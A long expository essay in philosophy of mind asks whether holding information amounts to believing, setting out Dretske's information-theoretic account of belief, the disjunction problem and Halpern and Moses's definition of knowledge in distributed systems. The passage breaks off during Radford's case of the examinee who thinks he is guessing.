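# Does Having Information Amount to Believing?

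## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers of mind and epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask whether having information about the world amounts to believing something about it. Four cases illustrate the range of this question.

A thermostat reads 20 degrees and leaves the boiler off. A dog hears a car pull up and goes to wait at the door. A person walks around a chair because their visual system registers it, yet sincerely denies seeing anything there. A language model, a computer program that has learned to continue text from a large number of examples, completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

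All four systems hold information, in the sense that each is in a state that depends lawfully on some fact and that its own processes can use. People disagree about which of them believe anything. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), argues that even a simple thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, though it has no opinion about anything else, not even whether the heat is on. McCarthy concedes that a thermostat can be understood without ascribing beliefs to it, and makes the claim partly as a provocation, but maintains that it is legitimate. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called the claim about thermostats his personal favourite among exaggerated claims made for computers.

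People do, however, explain what a cat or a dog does by what it wants and thinks. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* gives the example of a cat that meows at the door because she wants to come in. But Donald Davidson, whose arguments the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets out, held that no creature without a language has beliefs. For cases like the person who walks round the chair, the summary of the subject on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists states of parts of the mind among those that carry information but seem to fall short of belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, suggest that language models might count as believers on more theories than older machines did, if their ways of representing the world are complex enough.

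These disputes are only partly about the facts, and depend a good deal on what "belief" means. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich observes that some philosophers think animals obviously have beliefs and others think they obviously don't. He argues that these philosophers disagree about whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals, given fairly uncontroversial assumptions about what animals are like. Two people could agree on everything a dog can do and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

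### Content and attitude

In philosophy, "belief" has a broader sense than in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it, roughly, as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. They don't require reflection, or the conviction or doubt that "I believe that..." often expresses in ordinary English.

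The *content* of a state is how it represents things as being, and it determines when the state is correct. A belief that the mug is on the desk is correct if the mug is on the desk. Most philosophers describe belief as a *propositional attitude*, an attitude that a subject takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence and its translation into another language both express. If one person hopes that there is intelligent life around Alpha Centauri, another doubts it and a third believes it, they take different attitudes towards the same proposition.

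A state can have content without being a belief. Someone can picture railway tracks meeting in the distance without believing that they meet. Desires also have content, but a desire, unlike a belief, is not mistaken when its content is false. Showing that the dog at the door believes its owner is there therefore requires showing both that the dog's state represents the owner as being there and that the dog takes this to be so.

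Contents are also finer than the facts they concern. Sam may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they are the same person. Information is coarser. A thermometer that indicates that a room is at 20 degrees Celsius also indicates that it is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but a person who has never heard of Fahrenheit can believe the first without believing the second. A natural explanation is that a belief depends on how the believer thinks of things, and hence on the believer's *concepts*. A concept is what a thinker must have to think of something as a thing of a certain kind, though accounts of what that takes differ widely.

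### Whose state it is, and when

Beliefs ordinarily belong to a whole person or animal, but many of the states that psychologists describe belong to parts of one. Theories of vision such as David Marr's posit early stages of processing that register "zero-crossings", mathematical markers of abrupt changes of brightness in the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) points out that the average perceiver has no concept of a zero-crossing. The visual system still holds the information, but it would be strange to conclude that the perceiver has beliefs about zero-crossings. Philosophers call states like these, which belong to the visual system, *subpersonal*, in contrast to the *personal* states of the perceiver. Some, including John McDowell, deny that subpersonal states literally have content; on that view, people who study vision speak only as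 if these states had content. The chair in the corridor raises the same issue, because the visual system's information about the chair does not yet settle whether the person believes that a chair is there.

Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom crosses his mind. His belief is *occurrent* when he has it in mind and *standing* (or dispositional) the rest of the time. On a common picture of the mind, a standing belief is a representation in memory, and it becomes occurrent when that representation is used. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, so a system can believe something without having it in mind at the moment. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, thinks these terms are misleading because they suggest two kinds of belief, when the difference is only whether the belief is in use, just as a key has the same shape whether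 it is turning in a lock or lying in a pocket.

Some philosophers add a further class, *tacit* beliefs, which a person has never considered but would easily derive. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets would agree at once that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. If these count as beliefs, people believe many things that their minds do not store as separate items of information. Byrne resists this as well, arguing that being disposed to believe something is not the same as believing it, just as being disposed to break is not the same as being broken. That seems right for at least some examples, since few people who learn that a stopped clock is right twice a day would say that they had believed it all along.

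### Knowledge

Whether a system believes matters partly because it bears on whether the system knows anything. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, and most accounts since then repair it but still require belief. Some philosophers instead explain belief in terms of knowledge. Timothy Williamson treats mere belief as a botched form of knowledge, and Byrne follows him, but Byrne too assumes that whoever knows something believes it, an assumption that a minority of philosophers reject.

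All this concerns knowledge *that* something is so. Knowing *how* to ride a bicycle is different and has no obvious counterpart in believing.

On the usual view, then, anything that knows something has at least one belief. McCarthy asks whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He is inclined to say that it does, because crediting it with that knowledge might help someone repair it. If both he and the usual view are right, the thermostat has at least one belief. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say that the thermostat knows only in a loose sense, or give up the usual view.

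### The argument from concepts

One argument would settle many of these cases at a stroke. It has three lines:

1. Believing requires concepts.
2. This system holds information without concepts.
3. So this system does not believe.

Starzak and Newen report that writers sometimes make whether animals have beliefs depend on whether they have concepts, so that anyone who denies that animals have concepts also denies that they have beliefs.

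How much the argument proves depends on what "without concepts" means. If the thermometer has no concepts at all, the argument shows that it has no beliefs. The dog may lack the concept of an owner but have other concepts, in which case the argument shows only that it does not believe *that its owner is home*. The person in the corridor has the concept of a chair, so here the second line has to be about the person's state rather than the person. The Brains Blog's *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* quotes a definition from an earlier paper of Byrne's, on which a mental state has nonconceptual content if it is possible to be in that state without possessing all the concepts that characterise the content. Someone who has the concept of a chair can still be in such a state. The argument then becomes that beliefs are *conceptual states*, which nobody can be in without the relevant concepts,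 that the visual system's registering of the chair is a *nonconceptual state*, and that the registering is therefore not a belief.

A thing can lack concepts without having nonconceptual states of this kind. *Content, illusion, partition* gives the example of a refrigerator, which has no conceptual capacities, but whose states have no nonconceptual content either because they are physical and not mental. A critic of McCarthy could likewise deny that a thermostat has beliefs on the ground that none of its states are mental, without asking about its concepts.

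Philosophers have resisted the argument in three ways. Some deny that believing requires concepts. McCarthy does so in effect, since he attributes beliefs to the thermostat but not the concepts. Newen and Starzak make a related criticism of Davidson's and Stich's arguments. They say the strongest version makes human believing more intellectual than it is, and so demands too much of animals (their abstract is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*). Anyone who denies that believing requires concepts must explain what else separates a believing dog from a thermometer, unless, like McCarthy, they accept that the thermostat has beliefs.

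Others accept that belief requires concepts but deny that the system lacks them. Byrne argues this way about bees, which learn to fly through mazes and can tell two objects from three. It seems natural to say that bees know things. Knowledge requires belief, and belief requires concepts, so bees have concepts. Each step follows, but Byrne uses a thin notion of a concept, on which having the concept *dog* is having some belief or other about dogs as such. A philosopher who doubts that bees believe anything will doubt for the same reason that they have concepts in this sense. The argument therefore depends on the claim that bees know things, and a sceptic could explain the abilities Byrne cites by saying that bees merely hold information.

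Another view is that "belief" names more than one thing, so the argument may succeed for one and fail for another. The dissertation *How Beliefs are like Colors* separates the attitudes that people attribute to one another, and to other animals, in ordinary life from the states that some cognitive scientists posit under the same name. Schwitzgebel, writing about AI systems, proposes the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness. This reply risks being too easy, since almost any disagreement disappears if each side can use the word in its own sense, so it needs independent evidence that the states differ.

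### Two ways of attributing a belief

Part of the difficulty comes from the sentences people use to attribute beliefs. In "The dog believes its owner is home", it is not obvious whether "owner" and "home" express the dog's concepts or the speaker's.

A *conceptual attribution* credits a system with the concepts used to describe its state. On this reading, the sentence is true only if the dog thinks of someone as its owner and of some place as a home. An owner is a person with certain rights over a piece of property, and it is hard to believe that the dog has any idea of that. A *nonconceptual attribution* describes the state in the attributor's own terms and leaves open how the system thinks of things, or whether it thinks of them at all. On this reading, the sentence means that the dog is in a state that is correct if a certain person is in a certain building. The speaker uses "owner" and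 "home" only as labels for the person and the building, so "The dog believes that the woman who pays the mortgage is in the house" would be just as true, though odd to say.

Philosophers usually take attributions of belief to be conceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on nonconceptual content states a widely held rule, the *conceptual constraint*, that a description of what someone believes should use only concepts that the person has. Nobody would use the language of particle physics to describe an ordinary driver's belief that the car is in the driveway. Some arrangement of particles makes the belief true, but a description in those terms would miss how the driver thinks of the situation.

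Everyday speech is looser, even about people. Davy, a preschooler, finds his new teacher too strict. His mother reports that Davy thinks "the new Mexican teacher" is too strict, although Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican. Philosophers call this a *de re* attribution, which picks out what the belief is about without claiming to capture how the believer thinks of it. Only the phrase for the teacher is the mother's own, since she does mean to credit Davy with some notion of strictness. In a fully nonconceptual attribution, every term may be the attributor's own.

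According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong held that reports of animals' beliefs are ordinarily *de re*. Saying that Fido believes that the cat is up the tree identifies the situation that Fido's belief concerns, but leaves open how Fido thinks of it. Armstrong still supposed that Fido has concepts of his own, which pick out the same animals, plants and relation as the words "cat", "tree" and "up". McCarthy did not suppose that the thermostat has such concepts. He wrote that it believes that the room is too cold, but that there is no need to say that it understands "too cold", because the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

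Showing that a dog has no concept of ownership therefore refutes the conceptual attribution but not the nonconceptual one. The nonconceptual attribution may not be enough to show that the dog has beliefs, though, because we can describe the thermometer in a heating control in the same way, as being in a state that is correct if the room is at 20 degrees. Many people who would accept that description would not call the reading a belief.

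## How information becomes belief: Dretske's account

The philosopher Fred Dretske asked what a belief involves that a thermometer's reading lacks. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he defined information so that both thermometers and brains carry it, then tried to explain belief in terms of it. His answer was that a brain forms a belief by discarding most of the information it receives, and that it has to learn which part to keep.

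### What a signal carries

Dretske began with the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a channel transmits. The theory measures information by the possibilities an event rules out. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely possibilities to one, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose someone sees the die and reliably reports that the number is odd. That leaves three possibilities, so the report carries log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit.

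A report that the number is below four would also carry 1 bit, but it would be a different piece of information. Amounts therefore don't tell us *what* a signal carries. The averages that interest engineers don't either. Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of the book, points out that there is no average of the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. So he added a definition of content. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

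P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, but P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is the thing the information is about, *F* is a property of it, and *k* is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of this, given the reading, is 1. The second half of the definition requires the signal to rule out a possibility that *k* leaves open. A driver who has just filled the tank already knows that there is petrol in it, so the gauge does not give that driver this information.

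The receiver's prior knowledge can also increase the information a signal carries. A chess player learns that the opponent's knight has not moved to a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's other pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could reach, the same signal carries the information that the knight is on the remaining square.

The probabilities have to rest on laws, not coincidence. If two neighbouring kitchens both happen to be at 20 degrees, the thermometer in one carries no information about the other. It would have read differently if its own kitchen had been colder, but not if the other had. The thermometer carries information about its own kitchen even if no one reads it. Dretske held that information existed before minds did and was the raw material from which they arose.

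### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske requires a probability of 1, which seems demanding because few instruments are perfect, but he finds the consequences of a lower threshold unacceptable. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a bird is male and 0.91 probable that it is an adult would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that the bird is an adult male is only 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is an adult male.

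He also wants information to survive copying, a requirement he calls the *xerox principle*. If the sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound should carry that information too. The principle fails if the threshold is below 1. If each of the two links has a probability of 0.91, and nobody ever presses the button without the bell ringing, then the probability that someone is pressing the button, given the sound, is again about 0.83. The chain therefore fails the test even though each link passes it. After ten such links the probability is about 0.39, whereas if every link has a probability of 1, it stays at 1 however long the chain is.

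His remaining reason comes from knowledge, which he defines, at least for perception, as belief caused by information. Someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Nobody can know from those proportions alone that the ball is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that anyone has that information. A higher probability isn't enough either, since a ticket holder in a fair lottery with a million tickets doesn't know before the draw that their ticket will lose.

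In *Probability and information*, a commentary published with the summary, Suppes replied that this takes Dretske out of the real world and into an idealised one. A lawyer's office may have information about where the lawyer is on holiday even if the staff can say only that the place is almost certainly somewhere on the East Coast. A Geiger counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when there are none, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment with one conveys no information. Suppes was not troubled by the arithmetic either, since he accepted that a conclusion resting on many uncertain premises is less certain than each of them and that information decays as people copy it.

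Dretske had already responded to worries of this kind in his summary. Anyone calculating what information a voltmeter carries takes some things as fixed: that the spring has not weakened, the resistance of the leads is stable, and no prankster is interfering. Dretske calls these *channel conditions* and sets the probability that they fail at 0. Without some such framework, nothing would carry information. He compares this to how we use the word "empty". A refrigerator with no food in it is empty even though it is full of air, because molecules don't count as things for that purpose. He concedes that deciding what may count as fixed is partly pragmatic, even arbitrary.

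That is a better answer to a sceptic than to Suppes. Suppes was concerned with the errors that persist when an instrument is working properly, which physicists have treated as irreducible since the eighteenth century. Holding the spring fixed does not remove them. Dretske could say that a pressure gauge carries the information that the pressure is between 95 and 105 units, rather than exactly 100. That works if the errors have limits, but not for a Geiger counter that occasionally clicks when no particle is there. Its click can carry the information that a particle was *probably* there, which is roughly what Suppes wanted to say.

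Much of Dretske's account of belief could still hold with a weaker notion of lawful dependence. But if the probability threshold were lowered to 0.9, a signal could carry the "information" that *s* is *F* when *s* is not *F*, unless truth were a separate requirement.

### Where information falls short of belief

Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. If a broken gauge reads half full when the tank is empty, it does not carry the information that there is petrol in the tank, since there isn't any. A driver who looks at the gauge may still *believe* that there is. Beliefs can be false, so having a belief cannot simply be a matter of carrying information.

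The difficulty affects any theory that explains what a state represents by what causes it. Fodor (1984) gives the argument in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. Suppose that a state is true if a certain situation obtains, and that it has this content because that situation causes it. A situation must obtain to cause anything, so whenever the state has its content, it is true. On such a theory it is hard to see how a state could ever misrepresent.

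The other shortfall is that information is coarser than belief. It can distinguish two properties that go together only by accident. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a brain state can depend on an object's being spherical without depending in the same way on its being plastic, and so carry the first piece of information without the second. But water contains oxygen atoms as a matter of law, so any signal that carries the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. A child, however, can believe that there is water in a glass without believing anything about oxygen.

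Voltmeters, thermometers and radios thus have states with a kind of content, and Dretske willingly finds "traces of mentality" in them. But he does not conclude that these devices believe anything. He says people differ from these simpler processors of information in how they process, encode and use it.

### Discarding information

Dretske's remedy starts by distinguishing two ways of encoding a fact, *analogue* and *digital*. His *Sensation and Perception* (1981), an extract from the book, defines these terms differently from engineers, who usually use them for continuous and discrete representations of a quantity. A signal carries the information that *s* is *F* in digital form if it carries no information about *s* beyond what follows from *s* being *F*. If the signal carries more specific information about *s*, it carries the information that *s* is *F* in analogue form.

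Someone who reads the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" learns only that about the cup. A photograph of the cup carries the same information, but only together with the cup's shape and colour and roughly how much coffee is in it. Similarly, someone can say that two boxes differ in size without saying which is larger, but can't draw the difference without showing which is larger.

Dretske imagines a device that helps a new driver change gear. A speedometer registers speeds in whole miles per hour from 0 to 99. If all the speeds are equally likely, each reading carries about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). The speedometer feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones.

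| Speed (mph) | Gear | Information in the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | First | 2.7 bits |
| 15–24 | Second | 3.3 bits |
| 25–49 | Third | 2 bits |
| 50–99 | Fourth | 1 bit |

At 43 miles per hour, the device takes in more than 6 bits of information and puts out 2. It discards the exact speed and classifies 32 and 43 together because they call for the same gear. Dretske thinks all recognition involves this kind of loss. A computer that could match only one letter A, in one typeface, at one size and angle, would not be recognising the letter. To recognise it, the computer has to ignore any features of a particular A that don't affect whether it is an A.

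Dretske distinguishes perceiving from believing in the same way. Perceptual experience is rich, like the speedometer reading, and a belief is selective, like the tone. Someone who glances at a red apple in a white bowl gets information about its colour, its size and the orange next to it, but the belief that it is an apple leaves all of that out.

In another of his examples, a person glances around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view. The person sees all 28 but has no time to count them, so doesn't believe that there are 28. According to Dretske, the experience contained the information that there were 28, but that information was not processed further. To support the general claim, he cites experiments with brief visual displays and two psychologists' comment on one of them that the viewer "can extract whichever part is asked for".

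The person in the room knows what 28 is, so a missing concept doesn't explain why they lack the belief. For Dretske, someone who believes something must have the right concept and have applied it to the information at hand.

### Learning what to keep

The gear device discards information as a believer does, and Dretske calls this a primitive form of generalisation. But nobody would say the device believes that it is time for third gear. Dretske thinks this is because it cannot learn. The speedometer registers whether the car is doing between 30 and 35, but the converter cannot learn to respond to that range instead.

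Unlike the converter, a child can learn new ways to code the information she receives. A girl with keen eyesight may get more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, yet the teacher knows that it is a daffodil and the girl does not. A magnifying glass would not help her, because she already gets the information she needs. Until she learns to code it in a new way, she sees daffodils without believing that they are daffodils. For Dretske, acquiring a concept consists in learning to recode information in this way, at least when the concept is simple and learned from examples.

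Learning also makes error possible. Dretske uses a map to explain how. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker made a mistake and the place is a car park. The ink has that meaning because mapmakers use blue to carry information about water. A particular patch may fail to carry that information, but it still belongs to a type of mark whose function is to carry it.

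Nobody assigns jobs to structures in the brain by convention. Dretske's proposal is that they acquire them in learning, and he describes how a child learns what a bird is:

1. Adults show the child birds, and other things that are not birds, and tell the child which are which.
2. The birds differ in colour, shape and position, so the child's experiences of them differ too. In time, a single type of structure in the child's brain comes to respond to what the birds have in common. (Dretske admits that he has no idea how this happens and calls it a miracle.)
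3. That type of structure now has the job of carrying the information that something is a bird. The child has the concept of a bird.
4. Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has triggered an instance of the structure, which represents it as a bird. The child has a false belief.

The instance in the fourth step doesn't carry the information that the aeroplane is a bird, because the aeroplane isn't a bird. The instance gets its content from the type's history, not from its own cause.

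The same history is supposed to deal with the oxygen problem. Every sample from which a child learns what water is contains oxygen atoms, so it may seem that the child's structure could equally have the job of carrying information about oxygen. Dretske's reply depends on which properties of a signal produce its effect. Suppose that two friends agree on a special knock of three quick raps, a pause, then three more. The noise may scare off a fly, but any equally loud noise would too. If the *pattern* makes the person inside believe that the friend has come, the information causes the belief, because the pattern carries the information.

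We can test which properties the child responds to. Rust and air both contain oxygen, so if the child does not call them water, the child was not responding to the properties that carry information about oxygen, even though that information was always present. The test separates water from oxygen only as far as the child's responses do, and Dretske allows that the child may start with an approximation of the concept and refine it later.

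### When does learning end?

Dretske's account depends on the difference between what happens while the child is learning and what happens afterwards. Fodor, who shared Dretske's hope for a causal theory of content, did not think this difference could support the account.

One of his objections is that learning has no definite end. Children learning what birds are keep meeting odd cases, and adults keep correcting them. If the child meets the aeroplane during the learning period, it helps determine which information the structure has the job of carrying, so the child need not be mistaken. If the child meets it a day after the period ends, the resulting belief is false, even though the child might have been in exactly the same state on both days.

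Fodor's other objection would apply even if the lesson had a clear end. A distant aeroplane triggers the child's structure now, and presumably would have triggered it during the lesson if one had been in the sky. Dretske says that the information a state carries depends on what would have produced it, which is why a thermometer carries information about its own kitchen and not the one next door. By that standard, even during the lesson the structure carried at best the information that something was either a bird or a distant aeroplane, not that it was a bird. But if that is the structure's content, the child who calls the aeroplane a bird is not mistaken.

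Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the term for a statement of the form "A or B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fodor's paper with the best-known form of the problem, and gives the example of a brain state that can be caused by both dogs and blows to the head. A causal theory has to explain why that state means *dog* and not *dog or blow to the head*. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, similarly argues that appealing to learning does not explain how misrepresentation is possible. If the laws that connect a structure to the world are the same before and after the lesson, then anything that can trigger the structure later could have triggered it earlier.

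The passage from Dretske that Fodor quotes suggests a defence. People who teach a child take care that the signals are strong enough to deliver the information, so they point to a robin on the lawn and not to a speck in the sky. If an aeroplane had come into view, they would have corrected the child, and the structure would have developed differently. This is plausible for children with attentive parents, but most animals learn without teachers. The defence also makes the content of the child's belief depend on what the adults would have said, and so on their own concept of a bird, which is the kind of thing the theory is meant to explain.

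### Later versions: functions and the control of behaviour

Dretske revised the account twice in the 1980s. In 1986 he relied less on lessons and more on *functions*. Suppose a short circuit makes a doorbell ring. In one sense the ringing does not mean that someone has pressed the button, because nobody has. In another sense it does, because the bell's function is to let people know when someone presses the button. Feser (2010) explains that Dretske called the first kind of meaning natural and the second functional. We give the bell its function, but Dretske suggested that there are also natural functions, which most plausibly come from an organism's needs.

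Dretske tried the idea on certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field, which guides them down into water with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up towards the surface, where the oxygen kills them. We could say that the bacterium's magnets have then misrepresented where the safe water is, or equally that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field and that they have done so correctly. The bacterium's need for safe water is not enough on its own to determine which description is right.

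According to *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (1994), Dretske therefore turned to more complicated organisms, which detect the same thing through several channels, and then added learning again. Suppose an animal can recognise a predator by its shape, its smell or its call. Its inner state then doesn't depend on any one of these signs, but a critic can still say that the state represents *that shape, or that smell, or that call*. If the animal can keep learning new signs, no fixed list captures what the state represents, because the signs change over the animal's life and what they have in common is the predator.

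The second revision, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gave the inner structure a role in controlling what the animal does, an idea already found in older theories of belief as a guide to action. In Stich's summary, an animal starts with an internal state C that indicates some condition F but has no particular effect on behaviour. Through conditioning, C comes to cause a movement M *because* it indicates F. Indicating F is now C's function, so C represents F. Since C also helps to shape behaviour, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

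The dog that waits at the door fits this pattern. A state of its brain occurs when the car pulls up. Because going to the door at those times has earned the dog a greeting, the state now causes it to go there. If a neighbour's car with a similar engine triggers the state and the dog goes to the door, the state has failed to perform its function.

The dog's learning is what Dretske calls a *structuring cause*, which he distinguishes from a *triggering cause*. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. A fall in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater. The structuring cause is somebody's having wired the thermostat to the heater and not, say, to the washing machine. On Dretske's view, explaining behaviour by a belief means explaining how the animal came to be wired to behave that way.

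A thermostat even has something like a representation, since its designer used a metal strip to control the switch because its bending indicates the temperature. But the designer gave the strip this function, whereas the dog's brain state acquired its function through the dog's own learning. Dretske can use this difference to answer McCarthy, who was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs.

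The new version connects content to behaviour more closely, but it still has the disjunction problem. If the neighbour's car could have produced the dog's state from the start, the state may only ever have indicated that one car or the other had arrived. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function does not yield representation, though it points the way to a better theory. Decades later, *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* still described the indeterminacy of content as a central unsolved objection to theories of this kind.

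Ludwig raises two further difficulties. Believing that someone has insulted me may lead me to hit them, plot against them or do nothing, depending on what else I think and want. If a state gets its content by coming to cause one particular movement, it is hard to see how that content could explain these other responses. Dretske could say that the state acquires a more flexible role, but then simple conditioning no longer explains how the state acquired that role.

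The other difficulty is that C acquires its function only once it causes M, so its having that function cannot explain why it came to cause M. The earlier fact that C *indicated* F explains that. If Ludwig is right, Dretske has not shown that the content of a belief explains what an animal does, although the state might still be a belief.

### Concepts without language

Because content depends on history, two creatures that are now exactly alike may differ in what they believe. Ludwig imagines a person who came into existence five minutes ago. We would explain this person's actions by beliefs and desires, as we would anyone else's. But on Dretske's account, the person has no past in which a brain state could have acquired a function, and so has hardly any beliefs. Ludwig thinks this alone is enough to reject the claim that explanations by belief are about how a creature came to be wired.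 Others may trust the theory more than their intuitions about such a strange case, but anyone who accepts the theory must also accept that examining a brain as it is now could not settle what its owner believes.

Dretske also allows exceptions to his learning requirement, since he accepts that creatures may be born with some concepts. The structures behind those concepts must have got their function from something other than the individual's own learning, presumably evolution. So the gear device's inability to learn can't by itself be what keeps it from having beliefs. A more defensible reason, which also separates the dog from the thermostat, is that the device's way of sorting speeds serves its designers' purpose.

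Dretske, then, accepts the first line of the argument from concepts, that nothing believes that *s* is *F* without the concept of an *F*. On his view, a creature without concepts perceives things but believes nothing about them, however much information it takes in. He disagrees with Davidson about what having a concept involves. For Dretske, it is a capacity to pick one kind of information out of varied experiences and give it a single form that can guide a consistent response. This definition does not require language. It may turn out that only creatures with a language have this capacity, but Dretske treats that as a question for experiment.

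Dretske also wanted to leave room for a frog, a rat, an ape or his own dog to know things without being able to give reasons for them. He is more cautious about the details. When he, his small daughter and his dog all see the same daisy, he sees it as a daisy and she sees it as a flower. "And who knows about my dog?" he asks. One could at least try to find out by his own method, much as one can offer a child rust and air to see whether it has learned about water or about oxygen. If the dog at the door gets up when its owner arrives on foot or by taxi, but stays put when a stranger arrives in the owner's car, it has learned to pick out the owner rather than the car.

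## Knowledge attributed without belief

For Dretske, knowledge is belief caused by information, so something without beliefs cannot know anything. But many computer scientists attribute knowledge based on information alone. A network designer may reason that a sender that gets an acknowledgement knows that its data packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observe that designers had long reasoned this way but kept the word "know" out of their formal proofs. They doubt that there is one correct account of what a processor knows, but the definition they mainly use is exact and does not mention belief.

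### What a tank's controller knows

Suppose the water in a tank can be at level 0, 1, 2 or 3. A sensor reads "low" at 0 or 1 and "high" at 2 or 3. A controller shuts the inlet valve when the reading is "high". The reading is the controller's only input, so the controller's state is the same at level 2 as at level 3.

A component knows that *p* if *p* holds in every possible state of the whole system that is compatible with the component's own state. In symbols, if *s* and *s′* are possible states of the whole system and *v*(*s*) is the state of the component when the system is in *s*, then

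*Kp* is true at *s* if and only if *p* is true at every *s′* for which *v*(*s′*) = *v*(*s*).

At level 3 the reading is "high", which is compatible with levels 2 and 3. The tank is not empty at either level, so the controller knows that it is not empty. The controller does not know that the level is 3, because it might be 2. At level 1 the reading is "low", as it would be at level 0, so the controller does not know that the tank is not empty.

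Whatever a component knows in this sense is true, because the actual state of the system is always one of the states compatible with the component's own. What it knows depends on which states the designer counts as possible, much as Dretske's definition depends on channel conditions. If the sensor can stick at "high", a high reading is compatible with an empty tank, so the controller does not know that the tank contains water. If the designer rules out sticking but the sensor sticks at "high" when the tank is empty, the system is in a state that the model leaves out, and the definition does not apply. A person who trusted the sensor in that case would have a false belief.

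The definition also allows a group to have knowledge. If we add a second sensor that reads "odd" at levels 1 and 3, then at level 3 neither sensor's reading fixes the level, but the two readings together are compatible only with 3. The pair of sensors therefore knows that the level is 3, though neither sensor does. Halpern and Moses call this *distributed knowledge*, which is what a component would know if it had both readings.

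Under this definition, even a component that never changes knows something. A bolt in the lid of the tank is in the same state whatever the level, so it knows everything that is true in all possible states, such as that the level is not 7. The definition doesn't require that anything be able to use the component's state, so a component can know something without holding information in the sense that a thermostat does.

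Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, describes an older approach in artificial intelligence, in which a machine knows a fact if it has stored a sentence of a formal language that expresses the fact, or can derive one from its stored sentences by rules of logic. The tank's controller has no stored sentences, so by that test it knows nothing. Rosenschein's alternative, the *situated-automata* approach, is based instead on how the states of a machine and its surroundings are related over time. The designer uses logic to describe the machine, but the machine need not contain any logic itself. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties*, defined knowledge as a correlation between the machine's states and those of its surroundings, and showed that knowledge defined this way could obey a standard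 logic of knowledge without any stored formulas.

### Knowing everything that follows

The controller knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If *p* is true in every state compatible with the controller's state, and *q* is true wherever *p* is, then *q* is true in all those states too. When the reading is "high", the controller knows that the level is 2 or 3, and therefore that the level is below 4 and prime. It also knows that there is no largest prime, because that is true in every possible state of any tank.

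Logicians call this *logical omniscience*, and it is a problem for the definition as an account of human knowledge. A student may know the axioms of geometry without knowing most of the theorems. Computers have similar limits. Suppose a processor receives a very long number that is the product of two primes. The number determines its factors, so the processor knows them under the definition, although it might need centuries to work them out.

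Halpern and Moses acknowledge that their definition attributes knowledge to a processor that is not aware of it and has done no computation to get it. They accept this when the aim is to show that processors cannot coordinate, because if processors could not coordinate even with all the knowledge their complete histories would give them, they cannot coordinate at all. When the aim is to show what a processor can do, they think the definition often has to take its computing power into account.

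In the same logic, the controller also knows what it knows and what it does not know. It knows that it knows that the tank is not empty, and it knows that it does not know whether the level is 3, but nobody would infer from this that it reflects on its own condition.

These attributions are nonconceptual. The engineer uses the words "tank", "empty" and "prime" to describe what the controller knows, but the controller needs none of these concepts. Like information in Dretske's sense, the attributions are coarser than belief. In this tank, "the level is 2 or 3" and "the level is prime" are true in exactly the same states, so the controller cannot know one without the other. Such contents are also hard to distinguish on Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, which uses possible states too.

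### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

Some philosophers have argued that people sometimes know things they do not believe. The best-known case is Colin Radford's from 1966, which Ambardekar retells in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Jean, a French Canadian, sincerely says he knows no English history. Tom quizzes him on it anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly certain his answers are wrong, but he gets five out of ten right, including 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth I died. When he hears that this date is correct, he supposes he picked it up in a Shakespeare course or somewhere.

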